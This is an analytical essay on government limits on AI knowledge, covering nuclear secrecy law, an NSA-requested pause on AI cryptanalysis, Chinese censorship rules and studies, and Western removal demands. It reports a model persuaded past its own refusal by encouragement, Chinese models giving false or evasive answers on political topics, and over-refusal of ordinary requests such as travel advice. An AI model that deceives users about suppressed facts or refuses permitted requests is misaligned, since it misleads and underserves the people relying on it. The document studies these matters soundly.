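Suppose a small company whose staff have no security clearances trains an open-weight model on public physics papers, old patents and declassified reports. A user running the model on her own computer asks it questions about hydrogen bombs. The model combines facts from three papers into a correct account of a design feature that the government has never declassified.

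This account may not be Restricted Data, because every fact in it is public and the *Progressive* case did not settle whether a new combination of public facts can be secret. If it can, a court would have to decide when the secret came into existence. If the model combined the three facts during training, the company may have held Restricted Data ever since and communicated it to everyone who downloaded the weights. But if the model worked out the answer only when the user asked, the secret first existed on her computer and the company never had it. Researchers might need months to establish which happened, if they could at all, and the company's guilt could depend on the result.

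The company's best defence would probably be its state of mind, since it could hardly have had reason to believe that the model would reveal a secret the company couldn't recognise. Its position would be worse if its tests had shown that the model was unusually good at weapons physics and it released the model anyway. The user might be in more legal danger than the company if she posted the account online, since she would have read it and chosen to pass it on, though she couldn't tell whether it was correct either.

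Before the release, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction by arguing that the company was "about to" violate the Act. Officials would have needed to know about the model, and their evidence would probably have been a secret test result. The company would have relied on the First Amendment, but a trial judge who followed Warren might well have stopped the release.

The Act would be of little use afterwards, because copies of the model would be all over the world and a prosecution might confirm that the model's account of the bomb was right. The Energy Department's rules also require it to publicly announce any decision to classify privately generated information. If the announcement identified the model, anyone could learn from it which file to download.

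### Obeying a rule that you may not read

The Energy Department does not appear to have published guidance on when a model or its output becomes Restricted Data, and there is no public record of the government using the Act against an AI developer. Prosecutors seldom use it even against people who leak documents. In 2008 they accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing Israel documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but they charged him with espionage rather than under the Act.

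On 12 June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to close access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on AFP, describes this as the first time the United States had used export controls to withdraw such a model. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Officials explained little about the restrictions, and the report does not connect them with nuclear information.

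Secret thresholds are also part of a review process that President Trump ordered that month. Developers may submit their most capable models to the government before release, and the National Security Agency assesses their cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). In August the administration decided not to publish the framework for these reviews, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported, so much of the industry did not know which models it covered. Open-weight models were exempt, but officials were considering including them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Voluntary review under secret thresholds burdens developers less than a criminal statute does,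 but it is just as hard to plan for.

After 1946, many physicists could not tell what they were free to publish, and some people called for the Atomic Energy Commission to issue detailed lists of unrestricted subjects, according to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Energy Department now publishes such lists, and an AI developer can use them to some extent by keeping the open subjects in its training data and filtering out weapon designs and enrichment technology. OpenAI reported a similar step for deep research, listing the removal of sensitive material on nuclear and other weapons among its safeguards. Such a filter would probably also delete some lawful history and policy writing, and it would not stop a strong model from working out a design from ordinary physics. It would still be evidence that the company had tried to obey the law.

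The company would need testers with security clearances to find out whether the filter worked. The testers could report only whether the model passed or failed. One result would reveal little, but a company that kept making small changes and resubmitting its model could gradually learn where the boundary is, so the testers would have to limit the number of attempts.

Zhang and Henderson warn that informal conversations with the government might work for a few large companies but not for everyone else, and they call for published thresholds and a clear process. Anthropic's experience suggests that large companies shouldn't rely on such conversations either, since a dispute about military uses put all its contracts with the Energy Department under review. Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct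 nuclear secrets. Guarding plutonium and enriched uranium would still work in that case.

The government could fairly argue that nobody needs a classified guide to know that bomb designs are off limits. A developer can check for itself whether its model reproduces one. But when a model combines information from harmless papers into something secret, a developer without a clearance could read the answer and not realise it was secret.

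## The NSA and AI cryptography research in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find new weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. No company could have deleted information about these weaknesses from its training data, because nobody knew about them yet. According to several news reports, the NSA asked the leading American AI companies to stop looking for more.

### Anthropic's findings in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in encryption methods themselves. Claude had already found mistakes in encryption software, where programmers had implemented sound methods badly.

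One result was a weakness in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website. HAWK was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found the weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The other result concerned a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, which cryptographers study to learn how strong the full version is. Neither result affected any system in use.

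Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and to industry, and then published both results in full. It also worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin on a public test of how well models attack ciphers. It ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that put real systems at immediate risk. It wanted academia, government and industry to work this out together, but by December the government and a few companies were working it out in private.

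### What the government and the companies have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It didn't identify the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

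Eight large technology companies backed the call that day. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was at risk. Those two methods protect most web traffic and online banking. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes British officials who also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

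On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

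The statement announced no pause in research. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards cover internal models as well as the ones the companies sell, so they may limit what the companies' own researchers can do.

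### What unnamed sources told reporters

Everything known about a pause comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. On 30 November, The Information was the first to report that OpenAI had recently held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Any further work was to be confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

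On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The same day, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, in a story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

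These accounts differ on whether all the companies had paused. VandeHei thought it unclear, but Reuters' sources were sure that they had. Several outlets reported a similar story, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. Anthropic also published new research on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, on 30 November, when its work had supposedly been on hold for weeks. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on systems in use.

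The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the pauses on the record. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said that how such work was done, and "who sees what when", was a decision that "the government correctly has decided they get to make". He would be unlikely to have said this if the government had left the research alone, so the pauses probably happened in some form, but their terms are unknown.

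### Three proposed rules

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking.

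A clearance normally lets someone handle the government's own secrets, but this rule would require one to do mathematics on a company's own computers. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The rule could also miss many people capable of the work. The researcher who guided Mythos to the HAWK result was not a specialist, so an official checking the industry's lists of cryptographers might not have noticed the project.

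The limit on commercial users would be an output safeguard, and the companies have already said they are adding some. But attackers and defenders ask for the same help. A bank checking whether its encryption is sound has to ask how someone might break it, and a student designing a cipher should try to break it before anyone else does.

The first-look rule resembles the voluntary review that academics accepted in 1981, except that those academics could submit a paper to a journal at the same time and refuse any changes. Reuters' sources did not say how long the NSA could keep a finding to itself, or whether it would have to tell the people who maintain the affected system. Engineers could use a short delay to prepare a repair, but if the delay were long, the agency could exploit the weakness while everyone else remained exposed.

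Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would police them or how widely they would apply. Nobody has publicly described how a researcher could appeal. In 1980 Congress declined to give the NSA power over private cryptography, and the agency has not said what law it would rely on now. The Commerce Department still has some export powers over encryption. It might use them to stop a company from sending a finding abroad or showing it to foreign staff, but export rules would not prohibit the company from making the discovery.

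A voluntary arrangement might give the government a legal power it otherwise lacks. The government ordinarily can't classify a finding that a company makes entirely alone, because it had no part in producing the finding. But if a small team at the company coordinates its research with the NSA, the government could argue that it helped produce the result. A company would be wise to get the status of its findings in writing before agreeing.

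### Has the government blocked other models?

VandeHei also wrote that the administration had privately "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or indicate who had told him.

Some of this is already public, including the NSA's part in the voluntary reviews of new models. In August a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In June the government had also forced Anthropic to close access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is one known case of officials pulling back models after release. But the NSA's wish to test every model does not show that it has rejected any, and there is no public evidence of the other cases. For now the claim depends on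 one reporter's word, though it may be true, since a secret refusal would leave little trace.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the June restrictions had cut off part of the NSA from the model. San Diego Sun's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a reprint from the Russian outlet RT, cites The New York Times as reporting that the NSA had been using the model to find weaknesses in software. Export restrictions can apply to a company's own foreign employees, but it is unclear whether the June restrictions did. The NSA's loss of access suggests that officials imposed the limits without fully working out who depended on the model.

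### Deleting a fact and preventing a discovery

A developer that wants to keep dangerous virology out of a model can start by deleting papers on the subject from the training data. It can't do this with an undiscovered weakness in an encryption method, because there is no document to remove or keyword to search for. The model finds the weakness by combining general mathematical skill, the published literature on cryptography and a lot of computing time. Deleting that literature would make the model worse at helping programmers protect data, and a strong enough model might work out much of the missing material from related knowledge.

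The developer therefore has to prevent the search. It can tell its staff not to run it, train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, or ration computing time. All of these leave the ability in place, so a model that won't attempt a problem may still be able to solve it. In July Claude at first declined to work on the common cipher because it believed that improving on earlier attacks was impossible. A few encouraging messages persuaded it to try, and it found an improvement.

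It is also hard to say which searches count as cryptography. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody has a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers. A mathematician who asks a model for better ways to factor numbers may have no interest in codes, but a fast enough method would break RSA. The company will miss this request if it blocks only those that mention encryption, but blocking all work on factoring would close off a field of mathematics that people have studied since ancient times.

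Pausing research is easier to reverse than deleting knowledge from a model, because a company can resume without retraining anything. It is also harder to verify, because it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can test a filtered open-weight model to measure what it doesn't know, but they can't tell from a model whether its developer has stopped looking for weaknesses. Inspectors would have to examine the company's computing records or question its staff.

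The harm done by a pause is equally hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents their filter had deleted and found hepatitis research among them, but nobody, including the official who asked for the pause, can know what discoveries it prevented. Some would have been attacks, and others would have been repairs or evidence that a feared attack doesn't work.

It is also hard to test a model for this ability without using it. A company can check whether a model knows a dangerous fact about viruses by asking a question with a known answer. To learn whether a model can find new weaknesses in real encryption, the company has to let it try, and a successful test reveals a new weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and give defenders time to act. If they have truly stopped, they will know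 less about their next models than they did about earlier ones. Tests on ciphers that nobody uses could provide some of the missing information.

### Is it the government's decision?

Altman called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought encryption was a somewhat special case because the government has a strong interest in it. His argument is reasonable, since a company that discovers how to read the world's private messages shouldn't be free to do as it likes with the discovery, and no company has a mandate to weigh the country's secrets against its own research plans. The NSA also knows which codes protect the government. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and described the government's approach as smart and proactive.

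Congress voted for nuclear secrecy, but it has not voted for these limits, and a private request from an intelligence agency has much less authority than a law. Altman can accept the request on behalf of OpenAI, but not on behalf of the bank that wants to test its encryption or researchers at other companies. OpenAI also depends on officials' goodwill in many other matters, so its agreement is only modest evidence that the request was justified.

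The NSA also has the same conflict of interest as when it reviewed academic papers. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the agency had influence over a public standard for generating encryption keys. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that it had secretly tried to undermine cryptographic protections, including through that standard, which the government's standards institute later withdrew. The NSA might still be the right agency to tell first about a new weakness, but it shouldn't be the only one told, because it may prefer to leave the weakness unrepaired.

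In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI politely objected to slowing research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that doing so will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This doesn't contradict Altman's remarks a day later, because someone can believe that the government should make a decision and also that it is making the wrong one.

### Theft, secrecy and the case for delay

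Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who pointed out that the companies police their own security. This is a better argument for stopping the research than for keeping it secret, because nobody can steal a discovery that an American laboratory never made. The officials have some grounds for concern. In September the NSA (2026) and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. But distillation is different from stealing a research result, and it may even count against a pause, because a Chinese company that copies enough mathematical skill could find the weaknesses itself.

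Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. She supports close coordination with security agencies and restraint in disclosing findings that threaten systems in use, since engineers may need time to fix those systems. But she distinguishes this from slowing down discovery, and doubts that mathematics can be contained within national borders or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on this.

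Much of the disagreement is about whether China is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of theft if an American company finds a weakness, and an 80 per cent chance that Chinese researchers would find it anyway. If these chances are independent, there is only a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that theft gives China a discovery it would not have made itself. In 80 per cent of cases, the American discovery could warn defenders about a weakness that China would have found anyway. If the chances are reversed, theft makes the difference 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the warning is useful only 20 per cent of the time. One theft might do more harm than one warning does good, but the case for a pause still gets weaker as Chinese models catch up. Better security at the companies would weaken it further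 by reducing the chance of theft without stopping the research.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By that measure, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. This probably overstates the loss, since the companies have kept improving their models and could return to cryptography with better ones. American models may also lead in general ability without leading in codebreaking.

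A stronger objection is that replacing the old encryption will take years. A June executive order gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace their methods for agreeing on keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace their digital signatures, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. If the pause is meant to keep the weaknesses hidden until everyone has switched to new encryption, it would have to last far longer than 90 days.

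Even a short delay has some value, though. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption can't protect a message that someone has already recorded, so the message stays secret only until the old encryption is broken. Many secrets also matter less after a few years. Delaying a rival's codebreaking by six months could therefore protect some people whose messages have already been collected.

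The announcements of early December may have shortened that delay, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* drew attention to Morland's secret. Every foreign laboratory could learn from the announcements that the old methods had weaknesses and that AI could find them, and Prince's advice gave a hint of where to look. The announcements were probably still worth making, because officials could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without giving a reason. But it is inconsistent to announce that a discovery is possible and then expect a pause at three companies to keep others from making it.

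### What defenders lose

Castro, who writes for a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported similar warnings from large companies and independent experts. The argument is much stronger for some research than for the rest. Defenders already know they should replace old methods such as RSA, so finding another weakness in RSA would not change the advice they get, though it might make them hurry.

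Defenders have more need for research that tests the new methods. The government is telling everyone to move to post-quantum standards, and people trust a standard mainly because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos found its weakness. If the companies had paused a few months earlier, the flaw might have gone unnoticed until HAWK was in use. A pause that stopped attacks on the old methods but allowed tests of the new ones would keep most of the benefit of finding such flaws early. It would be imperfect, because a technique that works on one system sometimes helps with another, but it would at least restrict the research that defenders need least.

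Reuters' sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated by the pause. Foreign researchers would be hurt most if it became a set of rules. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and under a clearance requirement, the companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign staff or give the key research only to Americans. One source said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

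This would be unfair to them and could defeat the purpose of the rule. A foreign cryptographer who loses her project in California still knows which approaches looked promising. She can take a job with a company in another country, where the NSA can't ask for a pause and has no right to see her results first.

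## Removal rules that reach beyond weapons

American limits on what AI models may know have mostly concerned weapons and codebreaking. China has had much broader rules since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep its training data and answers free of terrorism, pornography, and anything that harms the nation's image.

### What China requires

In 2023, seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or counts as "fake and harmful information". The Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a university can build a model for its own research without following them. The April 2023 draft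 had no such exemption.

The Measures don't specify how clean training data must be. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the numbers in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with much the same numbers, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

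Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation, and two concern accuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. Many would look ordinary in an American company's policy. None of the 31 mentions biological or chemical weapons, which TC260 brought up only in general advice about long-term dangers.

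Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent is "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means anything under the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source at all. It repeats the check after collection, filters whatever it has kept, and then tests both the data and the finished model. The 2025 standard sets these pass marks:

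| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

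The 5 per cent rule can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose a foreign news site has 100,000 articles and 6,000 of them break the rules. The company has to reject the whole site, including the 94,000 articles that don't. If only 4,000 articles broke the rules, it could filter those out and keep the other 96,000.

The last row of the table limits over-removal by failing a model that refuses too many ordinary questions. These must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". But a model that gives the official account of an event hasn't refused, so it can pass while giving the user little information. The company also writes both sets of questions.

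### Who checks the companies

Under TC260's rules, a company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report. The company submitted the report when it registered its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The regulator can make a company explain where its training data came from, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

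In practice, the regulator seems to demand more than the published documents. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies can misuse AI safety methods, cites reports that the regulator expects 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The 2025 standard sets minimums of only 2,000 test questions and 500 to be refused. The Diplomat (2025) described a Chinese safety assessment whose "politically sensitive" categories included territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion.

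The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 registered services by the end of October 2026. Another 955 applications that run on registered models had completed a simpler local procedure. Officials are unlikely to examine the training data of all these services closely. The American translators of the 2025 standard also doubted that its stricter parts were enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

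Companies have some influence over the rules. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Users have much less influence. The Measures let them complain about a service that breaks the rules, such as a chatbot that says something forbidden, but this gives them no grounds to challenge a refusal that the rules require. China also has no court independent of the Party that could strike down the categories.

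### Measuring what Chinese models won't discuss

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media.

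When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like this may do more harm than a refusal, because a user who is refused at least knows that something is missing. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

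These models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison is still useful because Pan and Xu tested other explanations. The Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were just generally worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

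Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a better design for separating politics from general caution. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so the same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

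This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a company will find it safer to refuse too much if officials can punish it for refusing too little, which would apply in any country.

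The same study found only weak evidence of an overall difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when Liu and colleagues reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

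Models from outside China also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a comparison of how models answer questions about political figures, found very high refusal rates for two Russian models when the questions were in Russian. Claude and GPT refused more often when the questions were in Chinese. Some of these refusals may have occurred only because the model had no information about the person.

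### Missing knowledge or withheld knowledge?

Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues can tell whether developers filtered the training data or later trained the models to refuse. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts to the same model than between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese-language text are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a company can filter English text too, so the comparison doesn't rule out deliberate filtering.

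Other research points mainly to later training, at least for Alibaba's Qwen models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but occasionally answered correctly, which would be unlikely if Alibaba had successfully deleted the subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a Qwen model's internal activity before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The two versions differed sharply on sensitive Chinese subjects, while a pair of American models did not. However, an early DeepSeek model that had only been pretrained also reacted unusually to these subjects, so companies' methods may differ.

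DeepSeek's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which offers another kind of evidence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using this reasoning to find what the model leaves out of its answers. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had the fact and withheld it.

Some of the restrictions are in the models' weights as well as in filters on the companies' servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 inherit its restrictions. They may inherit them only in part, since Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model, built on an American base, gave false answers much less often than R1. A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model could therefore unknowingly pass on some Chinese censorship.

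China's rules require developers to filter training data, but Chinese developers seem to rely heavily on teaching models not to discuss banned topics. This is probably because political history is much harder to delete than laboratory methods. A dangerous technique may appear in a few dozen papers, while references to the 1989 protests are scattered through decades of foreign journalism, biographies and novels.

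Chinese censorship can also affect models whose developers never agreed to it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because much of the Chinese text available for training comes from media that the state controls or censors.

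### An American president as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and includes under it the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of ordinary academic research.

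The order doesn't require anyone to delete a document. A company can meet part of the order by disclosing its standing instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. If the company breaks the contract and fails to correct the problem, the agency can cancel and charge the company for taking the model out of service. In guidance published in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect basic documentation on each model and to avoid demanding its weights. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules.

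A customer has a good claim to specify what it buys. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, and one that loses a contract unfairly can challenge the decision. The Supreme Court has also limited the conditions the government can attach to its funding. In 2013 it held that officials could decide what a grant paid for but could not make the recipient adopt the government's views as its own.

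The conditions could still affect people who never deal with the government. Maintaining two versions of a model is expensive, so a developer might change the one it sells to everybody, much as Microsoft planned to ship a single version of Windows NT worldwide under the encryption export rules. Ball and Hackemann cite American pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity in the same passage as China's controls. I don't think the two are very similar, because the American order is public and doesn't restrict private sales. But the administration defines its opponents' ideas as dogma, which makes it a poor judge of neutrality.

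### Europeans who ask for deletion

In Europe, private individuals and copyright owners make most removal demands, and they must give reasons. Aslam and colleagues trace the modern "right to be forgotten" to Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who in 2014 won a case against Google over search results about his old financial difficulties. The newspaper that published the information could keep it online. The European Union's data protection law now lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as free expression and public health. If the company refuses, they can go to a data protection authority and then to court.

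This right is difficult to apply to a language model. Aslam and colleagues distinguish between a model that never learned the information or has had it completely removed, one that has had it imperfectly removed, and one that retains it but doesn't act on it. Someone who asks for erasure probably wants complete removal, which usually requires retraining the model. They are more likely to get a block on the answer, and no standard test would let them check whether the information is gone.

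Blocks can also remove too much. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a man whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him. Later that year, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. OpenAI said an internal tool had flagged one of them, David Mayer, by mistake. A block on a name affects everyone who shares it, including people who want to be found.

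Copyright owners complain instead that models copy their work. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in the weights was itself copying, and that the legal exception for analysing text did not cover that copying. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

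The ruling was open to appeal, and other judges may not follow it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The cases concerned different laws and different kinds of model. But both courts published their reasons, so lawyers and engineers can compare them and argue about who was right, which they can't do with a secret list of forbidden subjects.

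A copyright claim also doesn't have to end in removal. GEMA wanted OpenAI to pay for licences, and a company that pays can keep the lyrics. Users are the main group not represented in court, and they might lose access to something that neither the claimant nor the company cares much about.

### How a British filter found a second use

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a system called Cleanfeed to block sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity funded by the industry, supplied a confidential list of web addresses. Cleanfeed first checked whether a customer was trying to reach a server that hosted anything on the list. It let nearly all traffic through, then compared the exact page requested in the remaining cases with the list, so BT could block one page without blocking the whole site.

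Hardly anyone objected to the purpose, but the foundation made mistakes. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia page to its blocklist because the page showed the cover of a 1976 rock album. The block also prevented many British users from editing Wikipedia, and the foundation reversed its decision within days.

In 2011 a group of film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Mr Justice Arnold granted the request that July under a copyright provision that Parliament had adopted in 2003. In finding the order reasonable, he relied on the fact that BT already used a suitable system for another purpose. BT accepted that the block was technically feasible and did not argue that it would cost too much.

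Similar orders followed against other providers and sites, including The Pirate Bay in 2012. In 2014, within ten years of providers first blocking child abuse images, Arnold extended blocking to websites that sold counterfeit luxury goods, including watches. No statute specifically provided for this, so he relied on the court's general power to issue injunctions.

### Was it a slippery slope?

The slippery-slope argument claims that accepting one control makes a worse one more likely. The British case supports part of it. The studios would probably have sued even without Cleanfeed, because they had a legal route to blocking a year before it existed. But Cleanfeed made the second control cheaper and easier to defend, since BT could hardly argue that blocking was impractical when it was already doing it.

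It is less clear whether the copyright blocks were worse than the system they grew out of. They served a less urgent purpose but arguably had better oversight. The foundation's original list was secret, and no judge had approved it. The studios had to prove their case against a named site in open court, where BT could oppose them, and Arnold explained his decision in public.

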